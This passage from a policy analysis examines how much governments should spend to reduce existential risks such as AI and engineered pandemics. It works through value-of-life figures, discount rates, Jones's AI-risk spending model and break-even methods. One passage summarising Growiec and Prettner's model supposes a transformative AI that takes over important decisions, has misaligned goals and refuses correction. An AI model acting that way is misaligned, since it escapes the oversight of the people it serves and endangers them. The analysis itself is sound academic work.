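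Toby Ord, whose risk estimates the chapter uses, objected to its account of longtermism. He argued that many moral views treat extinction as especially bad without demanding unlimited sacrifice. Someone might feel an obligation to the 10,000 generations before them and not want theirs to be the last. Believing that people matter equally whenever they live doesn't require crushing burdens on the present, just as believing that they matter equally wherever they live doesn't require a country to ruin itself for foreigners. A moral theory can limit what a government may force on its citizens. Ord also pointed to *The Precipice*, where he had noted that the world was spending less than a thousandth of one per cent of its income on existential risks. He had suggested multiplying that by at least 100, with 1% as a possible longer-term target. He thought this close to Shulman and Thornley's $400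 billion, which he put at 2% of a year's American GDP.

In reply, they narrowed their claim, saying they had meant only the argument from the vast number of future people. They accepted that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but objected that those arguments don't settle how much safety $1 billion must buy, so a government can't use them to decide when to stop spending. They also pointed out that the $400 billion covers ten years. That is about 0.13% of GDP a year, close to Ord's first target (around 0.1% of world income) but well short of 1%.

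For a finance ministry, the reply is persuasive. The cost-benefit formula gives a threshold, the one-in-3.3-million reduction in risk per $1 billion worked out above, and Ord's objection doesn't provide another. But Ord is right that longtermists don't have to support the underground colonies, and both sides favour budgets many times larger than today's.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and later ones add less. They illustrate this with an engineered pathogen that has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Either safer research or better detection would halve the risk to 0.5%, and adding the other measure would remove only another 0.25 percentage points.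 These numbers are illustrative, so the example shows that returns can diminish but not how quickly they do. If research on AI safety keeps producing results at much higher spending, a longtermist policy could reduce risk by much more than a cost-benefit one.

### The official figures

American agencies each choose their own VSL, and the figures are fairly close. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, web page updated 2026) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts its figure for prices and real incomes, so it rises as Americans get richer. Shulman and Thornley report 2021 figures of about $12.2 million for the Environmental Protection Agency and $12.1 million for the Department of Health and Human Services. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission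 dropped its policy, adopted two years earlier, of valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. Using a VSL of $14.2 million raises the $3.3 trillion in the first example to $4.7 trillion.

American discount rates have changed much more. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues Circular A-4, which governs the analysis of regulations. The 2003 version set rates of 3% and 7%. In November 2023 OMB lowered the rate to 2% and, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, explained when agencies could consider effects outside the United States. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* records that OMB withdrew it and restored the 2003 text in February 2025, after President Trump ordered the change in his executive order on deregulation.

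A risk budget is spending, not regulation, so a companion document, Circular A-94, matters more here. OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also revoked the 2023 version of that circular and restored the 1992 text, which sets a standard discount rate of 7% for public investment. The move from 2% to 7% cut the measured value of the same benefit ten years away by more than a third. An analyst can recover some of the loss by letting VSL grow with incomes, as the transport department has done in its figures.

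HM Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for judging public projects, had used a discount rate of 3.5% since 2003. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that HM Treasury commissioned, breaks that rate into three parts. Half a percentage point reflects people's preference for having things sooner, two points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, and one point allows for the risk that a catastrophe will wipe out a project's benefits. That last allowance is suitable for a bridge but makes less sense for a programme that exists to prevent the catastrophe, because such a programme makes every other project's benefits more likely to arrive, and a fixed rate does not count that gain.

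The chancellor cut the headline rate to 3% in the October 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Mark Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

More importantly for risk spending, the review by Freeman and Groom also recommended a rate of 1.5% for projects with strong "social insurance" properties, meaning those that pay off most when the country is in severe trouble. It named pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks as examples, and a department would have to persuade HM Treasury that its project qualified. A safety benefit of £1 billion in thirty years is worth £412 million today at 3% and £640 million at 1.5%. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab looks like a natural candidate for the lower rate. AISI would have to show that its testing prevents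 harm to the whole economy. Until HM Treasury grants an exemption, the safe assumption is 3%.

The *Green Book* has used a separate discount rate of 1.5% for health benefits, including lives saved. Freeman and Groom want to drop this rate and instead convert health into money each year, let its value rise with incomes and then discount it like everything else. They calculate that the result barely changes if the value of health rises by 2% a year. British departments have valued a prevented death at roughly £2 million in recent years, a small fraction of the American figure. Britain has about 69 million people, so a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of a global catastrophe ten years from now would be worth about £57 billion to it at the 3% rate. The £455 million that the Budget gave to security programmes would break even if it cut that chance by about one in 125,000.

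### Where the method is weakest

American agencies mostly derive the value of a statistical life (VSL) from how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people how much they would pay to reduce their risk. With both methods, the change in risk is typically around one in 10,000. The package that Shulman and Thornley priced lowers each American's risk of death by 5.5 in 10,000. At $10 million per life, that is worth $5,500 a person, or $550 a year for ten years, which people would plausibly pay.

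Under the formula, removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, or $142,000 at the transport department's current VSL. Many households couldn't pay that much, and people who have already given up a large part of their income will pay less for each further bit of safety. The straight-line formula therefore overstates the value of large reductions, and wage studies can't show by how much, because no employer offers jobs whose risks of death differ by one percentage point. Freeman and Groom advise against relying on a standard discount rate for projects big enough to change the whole economy, and recommend modelling people's welfare directly, as Jones's model does for AI.

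VSL may also be too low for deaths in a catastrophe. The US Environmental Protection Agency and HM Treasury have at times recommended a higher value for cancer deaths than for accidental ones, because dying of cancer tends to be worse. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same applies to dying in an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter, the collapse in temperatures and harvests that could follow a nuclear war.

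Valuing life-years gives a lower estimate of the benefit. Health economists often put a dollar value on a year of life in good health. A long-standing American benchmark is $50,000, or a little over $100,000 when updated for inflation and growth. At $100,000 a year, the package's benefit is $412 billion, barely above its cost. At $50,000, the benefit would be about $206 billion, which is less than the cost, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of the individual measures would still pass a cost-benefit test.

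Leaving out foreigners has the largest effect of any of these choices. The chapter defines a catastrophe as one that kills 5 billion people, fewer than 4% of whom would be American, so valuing every life equally would multiply the benefit by about 27. Agencies have counted harm to foreigners before, most notably in the Biden administration's estimate of the damage done by carbon emissions, but the 2023 guidance that explained when to do so is no longer in force. A government may reasonably decline to value foreign lives equally when it spends its taxpayers' money. It can still use the larger figure to persuade other countries to share the cost of measures too expensive for one country. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

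The table starts from their $646 billion and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Benefit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | $646bn | |
| Count only Americans alive today | $517bn | Lowers |
| Use $100,000 per healthy year of life | $412bn | Lowers |
| Discount at 3% instead of 7% | $945bn | Raises |
| Use the current transport VSL of $14.2m | $1.3tn | Raises |
| Count foreign lives at the same value as American ones | $17.8tn | Raises |
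| Package cuts the risk by 0.5 points | $3.2tn | Raises |
| Package cuts the risk by 0.01 points | $65bn | Lowers |

Most of the official figures that Shulman and Thornley chose lower the estimated benefit, which makes their estimate cautious in those respects. But the size of the risk reduction is their own judgement and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so officials have to decide how much to trust it. If the package achieved only a tenth of the reduction they assumed, the benefit would be about $190 billion, less than half the cost, even with the current VSL and a 3% discount rate.

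## How to turn that value into a share of national income

Shulman and Thornley started from a list of measures and asked whether it was worth the cost. A finance ministry may have to choose a total before anyone has drawn up such a list, so Jones calculated directly what share of national income the danger from AI would justify spending. The straight-line formula overstates the value of large risk reductions, and his method corrects this by accounting for the fact that each payment for safety leaves people with less to live on.

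### The rule

Jones reduces the country to one typical person with an income of y. She spends x of it on making AI safer and consumes the rest, c = y − x. After a period of several years, a one-time catastrophe either kills everybody or doesn't happen. Its probability is δ(x), which falls as x rises. She chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consuming now, which economists call utility. V is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts it because it comes later.

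She should keep adding to safety spending until the last dollar costs her as much in lost consumption as it gains her in survival. If u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar of consumption and −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending, that point is where

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns the left side into x/c, the ratio of safety spending to consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this ratio is s/(1 − s). Multiplying and dividing the right side by δ(x) then gives

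s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of remaining life is in years of consumption. For a rough case, Jones took an effectiveness of 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. American consumption per person was about $56,000 in 2023, which makes a $10 million life worth about 180 years of consumption. So

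0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and the share of income is also about 1.8%.

Jones revised the work several times in 2025. In January he called spending at least this much "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal". His slides for a July meeting reached the same 1.8% from different numbers, an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, and in August he returned to the original numbers. The two sets of numbers reflect quite different beliefs about the world, and he had no measurements to choose between them. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), keeps the figure of at least 1% of GDP a year.

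### The full model

The rough case treats effectiveness as a constant. In the full model, Jones assumes that the early money does the most good and that some of the risk will remain whatever anyone spends. He wrote the risk as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks. He chose a baseline value for each input and a range around it.

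| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10m | $5m to $15m |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones also cut the value of her life to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting.

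In the baseline case, the best policy was to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. That would remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction. Changing one input at a time never lowered the share below 5.9%, the result if money could remove only a fifth of the risk.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range. The mean share was 8.1% of GDP. The share was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. Raising the top of the risk range from 2% to 10% increased the mean to 20.7% and reduced the proportion of runs with a zero share to 12.8%. These percentages describe how much of Jones's chosen ranges leads to each result, not the probability that the United States should spend that much, because nobody knows whether a 2% risk is as likely as a 0.2% one.

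### When the answer is zero

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. Jones reduced this to an approximate test. The answer is zero if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness now means the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 at the baseline. Willingness to pay for eliminating all the removable risk is half of a 1% risk times 120 years of consumption, or 0.6 of a year's income. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, willingness to pay would fall to 0.12 and the product to 0.6, so the best budget would be zero. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best budget would again be zero.

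This conflicts with the rough case in the July slides, which also assumed a 0.1% risk but gave 1.8% of GDP. The rough case holds effectiveness fixed, which makes the first dollars implausibly productive. Suppose the country spent only the $10 million that CAISI receives. With an effectiveness of 0.1, spending 1% more, or $100,000, would cut a 0.1% risk by one in a million. For 330 million Americans, that is 330 expected deaths avoided at about $300 each. A rule with fixed effectiveness can never recommend zero, so the rough case is little help in deciding whether a government should start spending.

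### A cost counted once

The ten in the zero test stands for ten years of payments, which provide ten times as much safety as one year's. The model does not include the tenfold increase in cost.

Under the baseline answer, someone who consumes $56,000 a year would give up 15.8% of it for ten years, or about $88,000. In return, her chance of dying would fall from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $25,000 at $7.5 million a life. She would pay more than three times what the added safety is worth to her. She would also pay more than 0.6 of a year's income, which is the model's value for removing all the removable risk.

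The problem seems to be that Jones uses mismatched units. When he works out how much safety money buys, an income of 1 stands for ten years of GDP, so a single year's GDP is a tenth. When he values a life at 180, an income of 1 stands for one year's consumption. In his introduction, he correctly takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to remove a whole 1% risk and spreads it over 10 to 20 years, which comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. Yet the spending he derives from the full model is higher than that, for removing only a third of the same risk. The August slides have the same baseline and results.

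The next table sets his answers beside those from the same equation with the cost charged in every year.

| Case | Jones's answer, per year | With the cost charged every year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0% |
| Life worth $15m | 20.2% | 0% |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2% | 0% |
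| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 4.9% |

The simulations use the same equation, so the 8.1% mean and the 65% of runs above 1% are also too high. By a rough calculation over the same ranges, more than four-fifths of the runs would give zero with the equation corrected.

There is still a case for spending, because the corrected answer is very sensitive to two inputs, one of which is the size of the risk. With everything else at the baseline, the best share rises above zero once the risk passes about 2.4%. It is 2.7% of GDP a year at a 3% risk and 8.3% at a 5% risk, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. He deliberately chose a risk well below what those researchers gave, and with his numbers that cautious choice determines the result.

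The other input is how much the first money reduces the risk. Jones's baseline curve implies that the first $1 billion would cut the risk of extinction by about one in 9 million. The break-even figure from the cost-benefit formula was one in 3.3 million, so his first billion fails the test. But he set the curve by guessing what a whole year's GDP would do, and there is little reason to expect that guess to hold for the first billion in a field where a federal testing office gets $10 million. Shulman and Thornley assumed that their package, most of it biodefence, would cut the risk of death about 12 times as much per dollar. If AI safety spending began at that rate, the corrected model would recommend spending about 1.9% of GDP a year, even with a 1% risk.

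The rough case needs the same correction. Counting the cost for ten years divides 1.8% by ten, giving 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year. That is close to the 0.13% a year implied by Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion, though the agreement is partly luck because it depends on a guessed effectiveness figure. The $56 billion is 5,600 times CAISI's budget.

### A second model

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat the danger differently. Their subject is transformative AI, meaning systems that do every economically valuable task better than people. They describe the route to disaster as a series of questions. Does such an AI arrive? Does it take over the important decisions? Are its goals misaligned, that is, in conflict with human welfare? If its goals are good at first, does it refuse correction when circumstances change? With probabilities p₁ to p₄ for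 a yes to each, the chance of disaster is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every probability is one half, the total is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Growiec and Prettner stress that no expert has estimated the four probabilities separately, and they offer their own values only as illustrations. For instance, values of 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a total of about one in 10,000.

In Jones's model, catastrophe happens at a set date or not at all. Growiec and Prettner let the risk build up after an AI takeover, so an AI with harmless goals today could cause extinction decades later. Once machines do all the work in their model, output can grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots, which they expect to be 20% to 30% a year. An imaginary planner who cares only about human welfare then weighs this wealth against the chance of human extinction.

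*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that a planner would pay large sums to remove even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build the technology at all if no amount of money could bring the risk to zero. The paper's own summary on the LessWrong forum, which has the same title, calls the justified resources "really massive". These results measure willingness to pay to eliminate the risk, as does Jones's 0.6 of a year's income. A government can only turn that into a budget if it knows how much safety the money would buy.

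The two models both arrive at large sums mainly because they assume that each extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. In Jones's version, utility is a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is set at 1. Doubling consumption adds half a unit of utility, and no increase can add more than one. A year of life at today's living standards is worth about 4.5 units (180 divided by 40 years), so unlimited riches would make that year only about a fifth more valuable, while dying would lose all of its value. Someone with these preferences will give up a good deal of consumption to stay alive, whether the danger comes on one date or builds up slowly.

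Growiec and Prettner tested this by letting utility rise without limit. The planner might then accept AI's extinction risk, since enough wealth could outweigh it, but would still pay a very large amount to reduce that risk. The high value of safety is therefore fairly robust. The agreement between the models is weaker support for any particular budget, because two models that value life in the same way will both produce large numbers.

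### What the sums leave out

In his August slides, Jones calls the argument from the value of life "incomplete so far" because it lacks a figure for how effective spending is. He had ended a talk a month earlier by asking what evidence exists on this. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the paper in slides misdated 2023, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He questioned the 0.01 and asked what the investment would consist of. Jones addressed the uncertainty by simulating a wide range of values. The simulations show how much the result changes, but because the range isn't based on data, they can't show where in it the true value lies.

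The comparison with Covid is the easiest part of the argument to repeat. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that would kill about 0.3% of those it threatened, so a danger at least as large might deserve as much. Jones admits that the analogy has many limits. The pandemic was short, and there is little evidence that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with two colleagues, he had estimated that Americans would pay 28% of GDP to avoid Covid deaths altogether. The 4% was also lost output, most of which no legislature voted on. Shops and restaurants lost trade because people stayed at home, and a finance ministry cannot turn that loss into a line in next year's budget.

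Judith Chevalier points out in a published comment, *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), that people who stayed at home during Covid protected themselves first. Governments that paid for vaccines could likewise give them to their own citizens first, whereas a country that lowers the chance of human extinction protects every other country equally. She also questions Jones's assumption that people value avoiding extinction at the sum of what they would each pay to avoid their own death.

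She used asteroid defence to estimate what the United States actually pays to save a life from such risks. She put the programme's cost at a generous $3 billion and guessed that it had halved the danger. Over ten years, this would lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000, saving about 4,100 lives in expectation at roughly $0.75 million each. That is a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model. She doesn't conclude that Jones's value is wrong. Only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should not do this work, so the public may want the protection but be unable to judge how much to spend on a tiny risk. Voters would find AI risk even harder to judge, because experts disagree about the odds.

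Even a correct percentage would not be a government budget, because Jones's optimum includes private spending, and Chevalier notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. Lashkari adds that all American investment in AI was about 1% of GDP at the time, so spending 1% on safety would have matched the whole industry's investment. He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development. Jones assumes that people receive the same income from AI whatever they spend on safety, but most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast companies develop the technology. The cost of a slowdown is lost income, as it was in the pandemic, and governments might spend no more than the wages of inspectors.

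The last objection is that more money helps only if there is useful work to fund. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter responding to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) asked how much each dollar would reduce risk. The commenter pointed out that people in the field often accuse one another of making matters worse, and worried that a sudden $100 billion a year might do harm overall. An anonymous worry isn't evidence, but Jones's equation excludes that possibility, because in it more money always lowers the risk.

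Jones's public claims are more modest than his model's results. In January 2026 he told Gilson, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is", though he was sure it was far above current spending. He argued that even a 1% chance of disaster is enough to justify economically large steps. The August slides had ended with a smaller sum than the model's, a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, which he thought was straightforward to justify. If the cost is charged every year, his baseline inputs don't support even that, although a 3% risk or more productive early spending would. On the same slide, he asked which measures would work and suggested slowing down to invest in safety research or concentrating on narrow uses such as medicine.

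## How to decide when the probability is unknown

When the cost is charged every year, optimal spending in Jones's model is zero if the risk of extinction is 1%, and 2.7% of GDP a year if it is 3%. Nobody can tell whether the risk of an event that has never happened is 1% or 3%. Analysts of terrorism, floods and climate change have faced the same problem, and have developed ways to decide without knowing the probability, or at least to find out how much the decision depends on it.

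### Break-even analysis

The US Department of Homeland Security writes rules on matters such as airport scanners and passports. Their main benefit is attacks that don't happen, and nobody knows how many there would have been. For agencies that can't put a value on an important benefit, the White House's Circular A-4 recommends break-even analysis. For a security rule the sum is

attacks needed per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of attacks the rule would stop)

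Suppose a scanner rule costs $300 million a year and would stop half of the attacks it targets, each of which would do $3 billion of damage. The rule breaks even at 0.2 attacks a year, so it is worth having if terrorists would otherwise succeed at least once every five years. Officials still have to judge whether that is likely, but this is easier than estimating the frequency itself.

In 2011 the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied the method to the increase in US homeland security spending since the attacks of 11 September 2001, about $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra spending reduced the risk by 45%. If a typical attack was like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, which they thought might have cost $100 million had it succeeded, the spending would be justified only if there would otherwise have been at least 1,667 such attacks a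 year, more than four a day. They concluded that the country was spending far too much.

The table repeats their calculation for larger attacks. The $200 billion is a rough figure for losses from the September 2001 attacks, and the $5 trillion is an illustrative figure for losses from a nuclear bomb in a large city.

| Loss per attack | Attacks needed per year |
|---|---|
| $100m | 1,667 |
| $200bn | 0.83 |
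| $5tn | 0.03, or one every 30 years |

The last row makes the spending look defensible. It requires only a 3.3% annual chance of nuclear terrorism, while *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) uses 4% and quotes an estimate of about 7% by the political scientist Graham Allison. Mueller and Stewart could fairly answer that guards and passenger screening wouldn't stop 45% of nuclear plots. Still, the verdict went from absurd to plausible because of a choice about which attack to consider, and this sensitivity is the method's main weakness. The method is good at exposing programmes that would need an implausible number of attacks to be worthwhile. When the break-even figure is one nuclear attack in 30 years, governments still have to judge whether an attack is that likely, without a known probability to rely on.

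### A safety standard in law

In February 1953 a storm surge broke the sea dikes of the south-western Netherlands and drowned more than 1,800 people. The government's Delta Committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the new dikes should be, and he published his answer in 1956. A higher dike costs more to build and lets in fewer floods, so the best height is the one with the lowest total of building cost and expected damage:

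total cost = kX + p₀e^(−αX) × V/r

Here X is the number of metres added, k the cost of each metre, p₀ today's yearly chance of a flood, α the speed at which that chance falls as the dike rises, V the damage from a flood and r the discount rate. Dividing by r turns a yearly expected loss into a single sum today. The total is lowest where one more centimetre costs exactly as much as the damage it prevents, and at that height the yearly chance of a flood is

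p = kr/(αV)

If a dike costs €250 million per metre to raise and protects property worth €30 billion, the best flood chance is one in 10,000 a year, given a discount rate of 3% and an α of 2.5. If the chance today is one in 1,000, the dike needs another 0.92 metres, which would cost about €230 million and remove €900 million of expected damage.

The formula for the best flood chance does not include today's chance, p₀, so a mistake about p₀ changes how much the dike must be raised but not the standard it must meet. Mistakes are also fairly cheap. If the damage were ten times as large as estimated, the right standard would be one in 100,000, and reaching it would take another 0.92 metres and €230 million, because each extra metre cuts the flood chance about twelvefold.

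The committee recommended that dikes in the most populous part of the country withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years, with looser standards elsewhere, and parliament later put such standards into law. Economists, chiefly a team led by Carel Eijgenraam at the government's economic policy bureau, later took account of growing wealth behind the dikes, which requires raising the dikes again from time to time. Their work fed into the standards that took effect in 2017. These limit the chance that a stretch of dike fails, in most cases to between one in 300 and one in 100,000 a year. For a stretch near the Borssele nuclear power station, the limit is one in a million. The law also rests on a minimum standard that no resident behind the dikes should face more than a one-in-100,000 chance a year of drowning in a flood. Where the economic optimum is stricter than this minimum, as it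 is around many cities, the government can use the optimum.

The weak point is α. Van Dantzig had reliable water levels for well under a century and had to extend the curve to storms expected once in 10,000 years. Nuclear engineers similarly combine the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate the chance of a reactor accident. No comparable record exists for an AI system or an engineered virus. A parliament could still write a tolerable probability into law, as the Dutch did with their minimum, but inspectors could not yet show that a laboratory had met it. It is also unknown whether the next €230 million of safety research would cut the danger tenfold or hardly at all.

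### When the worst outcomes dominate

Extending a curve beyond the records is especially risky if the curve falls slowly. Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a one-in-100 chance, a loss of $10 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance, and each further tenfold increase in the loss is ten times less likely. Every step adds $10 million to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as the analyst includes larger disasters. Statisticians say that a distribution whose extremes become rare this slowly has a fat tail. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the steps would add $10 million, $1 million, $100,000 and so on, and the total would never pass about $11.1 million. The bell curve has a thin tail, and results more than three standard deviations above its average occur only 0.13% of the time (Conte and Kelly, 2021).

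The economist Martin Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are nearly unavoidable when people learn about a danger from limited data. An analyst who believes that outcomes follow a bell curve still has to estimate its width from a finite number of observations, and allowing for the chance that the true width is much larger fattens the tail. In the usual economic models, the value of an extra unit of consumption also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Far enough into the tail, this value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the amount that people today should give up for one guaranteed unit of future consumption becomes infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

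Weitzman didn't think a society should pay an infinite price. He set a floor under consumption, at a level so low that it amounts to death, and calculated it from how much people value survival. If survival is worth 1,000 years of consumption, a society facing a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid it. He suggested that an ordinary value of a statistical life corresponds to roughly 100 years of consumption, which gives about 33% in the same equations. The floor makes the answer finite, but the answer still depends on the value of a civilisation's survival, which nobody has measured.

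His climate figures were no firmer. He used 22 published studies and an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soil to estimate a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates "unbelievably crude", claimed only that they point to more caution, and admitted that he didn't know how much more. Two years later Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about the particular mathematics.

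He also named other dangers that might belong in the same class, including pandemics, biotechnology, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. His test for ranking them was how much experience and basic science limit the worst case. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits, and he put the chance of a huge impact in the next two centuries at about a ten-thousandth of the chance of a climate cataclysm. He didn't rank runaway computers, but by his test they would come near the top, because neither past data nor established theory sets a limit on the damage.

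William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem requires the value of avoiding zero consumption to be infinite, which he thought unrealistic. It also requires a tail that is fat enough compared with people's risk aversion, which measures how fast an extra dollar gains value as they get poorer. (At a risk aversion of 2, halving consumption makes the extra dollar worth four times as much.) To see how fat real tails are, he collected ten-year falls in output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of his observations. The pattern suggested that the theorem would apply only at a risk aversion of about 4 or more, which he considered higher than people normally show.

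This is less reassuring than it sounds. Martin and Pindyck say that economists usually put risk aversion between 2 and 5. The data also cover collapses of single countries, whose neighbours could still trade with them and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a collapse of the whole world. Weitzman raises the same problem with finite records.

Nordhaus's objection about policy matters more for a budget. The theorem concerns how bad outcomes could get and doesn't model any decision. A budget should count only the extreme outcomes that spending could make less likely or less severe. If the worst asteroid is too large for any rocket to deflect, the enormous damage it would do shouldn't affect how much a government spends on rockets.

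He also described a practical check, for example for deciding how far to build from an earthquake fault. An analyst works out the best distance while ignoring every earthquake rarer than one in 100 years, then repeats the calculation with cut-offs of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and so on. If the distance settles at about 100 metres, the rarest events don't matter much. If it keeps growing, from 200 to 400 to 1,000 metres, no calculation will produce a best distance and officials have to choose a limit on other grounds. A ministry could run the same check on a pandemic budget by including steadily worse outbreaks. Nordhaus (2011) later concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule shows when cost-benefit analysis applies.

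### Several catastrophes at once

Martin and Pindyck showed why, when the sums are large, it can be a mistake for a government to approve measures against pandemics, nuclear terrorism and AI together, even if there is a fair case for each.

The simplest example has two catastrophes, both certain to happen at a known future date unless prevented. Each would halve consumption. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the future date. Consumption starts at 1, and people's welfare in each period is −1/consumption, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 2. If both catastrophes happen, future consumption falls to a quarter.

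| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each project is worth funding when judged alone, because people would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent either disaster and preventing it costs 35%. But they would give up only 60%, not 80%, to prevent both. After giving up 40% to prevent one, they would give up at most a third of their remaining consumption to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% it costs. The best choice is therefore to prevent one disaster and accept the other, even though the two are identical.

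The other disaster does make each project more valuable than it would be alone. If only one catastrophe threatened, people would pay at most 33% to prevent it. A second threat makes the future poorer, so protecting what remains is worth more. An agency is therefore partly right to cite other dangers in support of its own budget, but efforts to prevent those dangers compete with it for money.

Choosing the best project and then moving down the list doesn't work either. In another of their examples, preventing one large catastrophe costs a third of consumption, and people would pay up to half. Preventing each of two smaller ones costs a fifth, and people would pay up to three-eighths. On a scale where doing nothing scores 1, preventing only the large one scores 1.33, preventing all three scores 1.37, and preventing just the two smaller ones scores 1.41. The best set therefore leaves out the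 large catastrophe, even though preventing it scores higher than preventing either smaller one alone.

To find the best set of dangers to prevent, an analyst has to compare every combination. Martin and Pindyck did this for seven dangers, using rough estimates of how often each would strike, how much consumption it would destroy and what it would cost to prevent. At a risk aversion of 2, the best policy was to prevent five and accept earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At 4, it was to prevent the climate catastrophe but accept bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. In both cases, preventing any one of the seven would have been worth the cost if considered alone.

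They then varied both risk aversion and the discount rate. The chosen set changed repeatedly, but it always included a "mega-virus" with a 2% chance of striking each year and an assumed prevention cost of 2% of consumption. Varying the assumptions this way is probably the best use of the method when probabilities are poorly known. A project that stays in the best set across the whole plausible range is a safe choice, and one that drops in and out needs better estimates first.

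The method requires more numbers than the others, since an analyst needs the frequency and size of every danger and the price of averting it. It also treats a catastrophe as a permanent drop in consumption that can happen repeatedly. Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into lost consumption, counting the death of 1 per cent of the population as a drop of at least 5 per cent, but extinction doesn't fit their equations. The interaction between projects hardly matters to AI budgets at present, because testing offices with a few million dollars remove only a small part of any risk and leave people about as rich as before. It would matter to a government that spent several per cent of national income on AI safety and wanted to spend a similar sum on biodefence.

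### Tiny chances of vast losses

A critic can object that this reasoning would let anybody with a frightening story claim the entire budget, because even a minute chance of a large enough loss seems to justify spending any amount of money. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a 2009 dialogue by Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can always raise the offer until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. Nordhaus made a similar point with an asteroid that a government could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the government should pay even when the chance of impact is one in 10²⁰.

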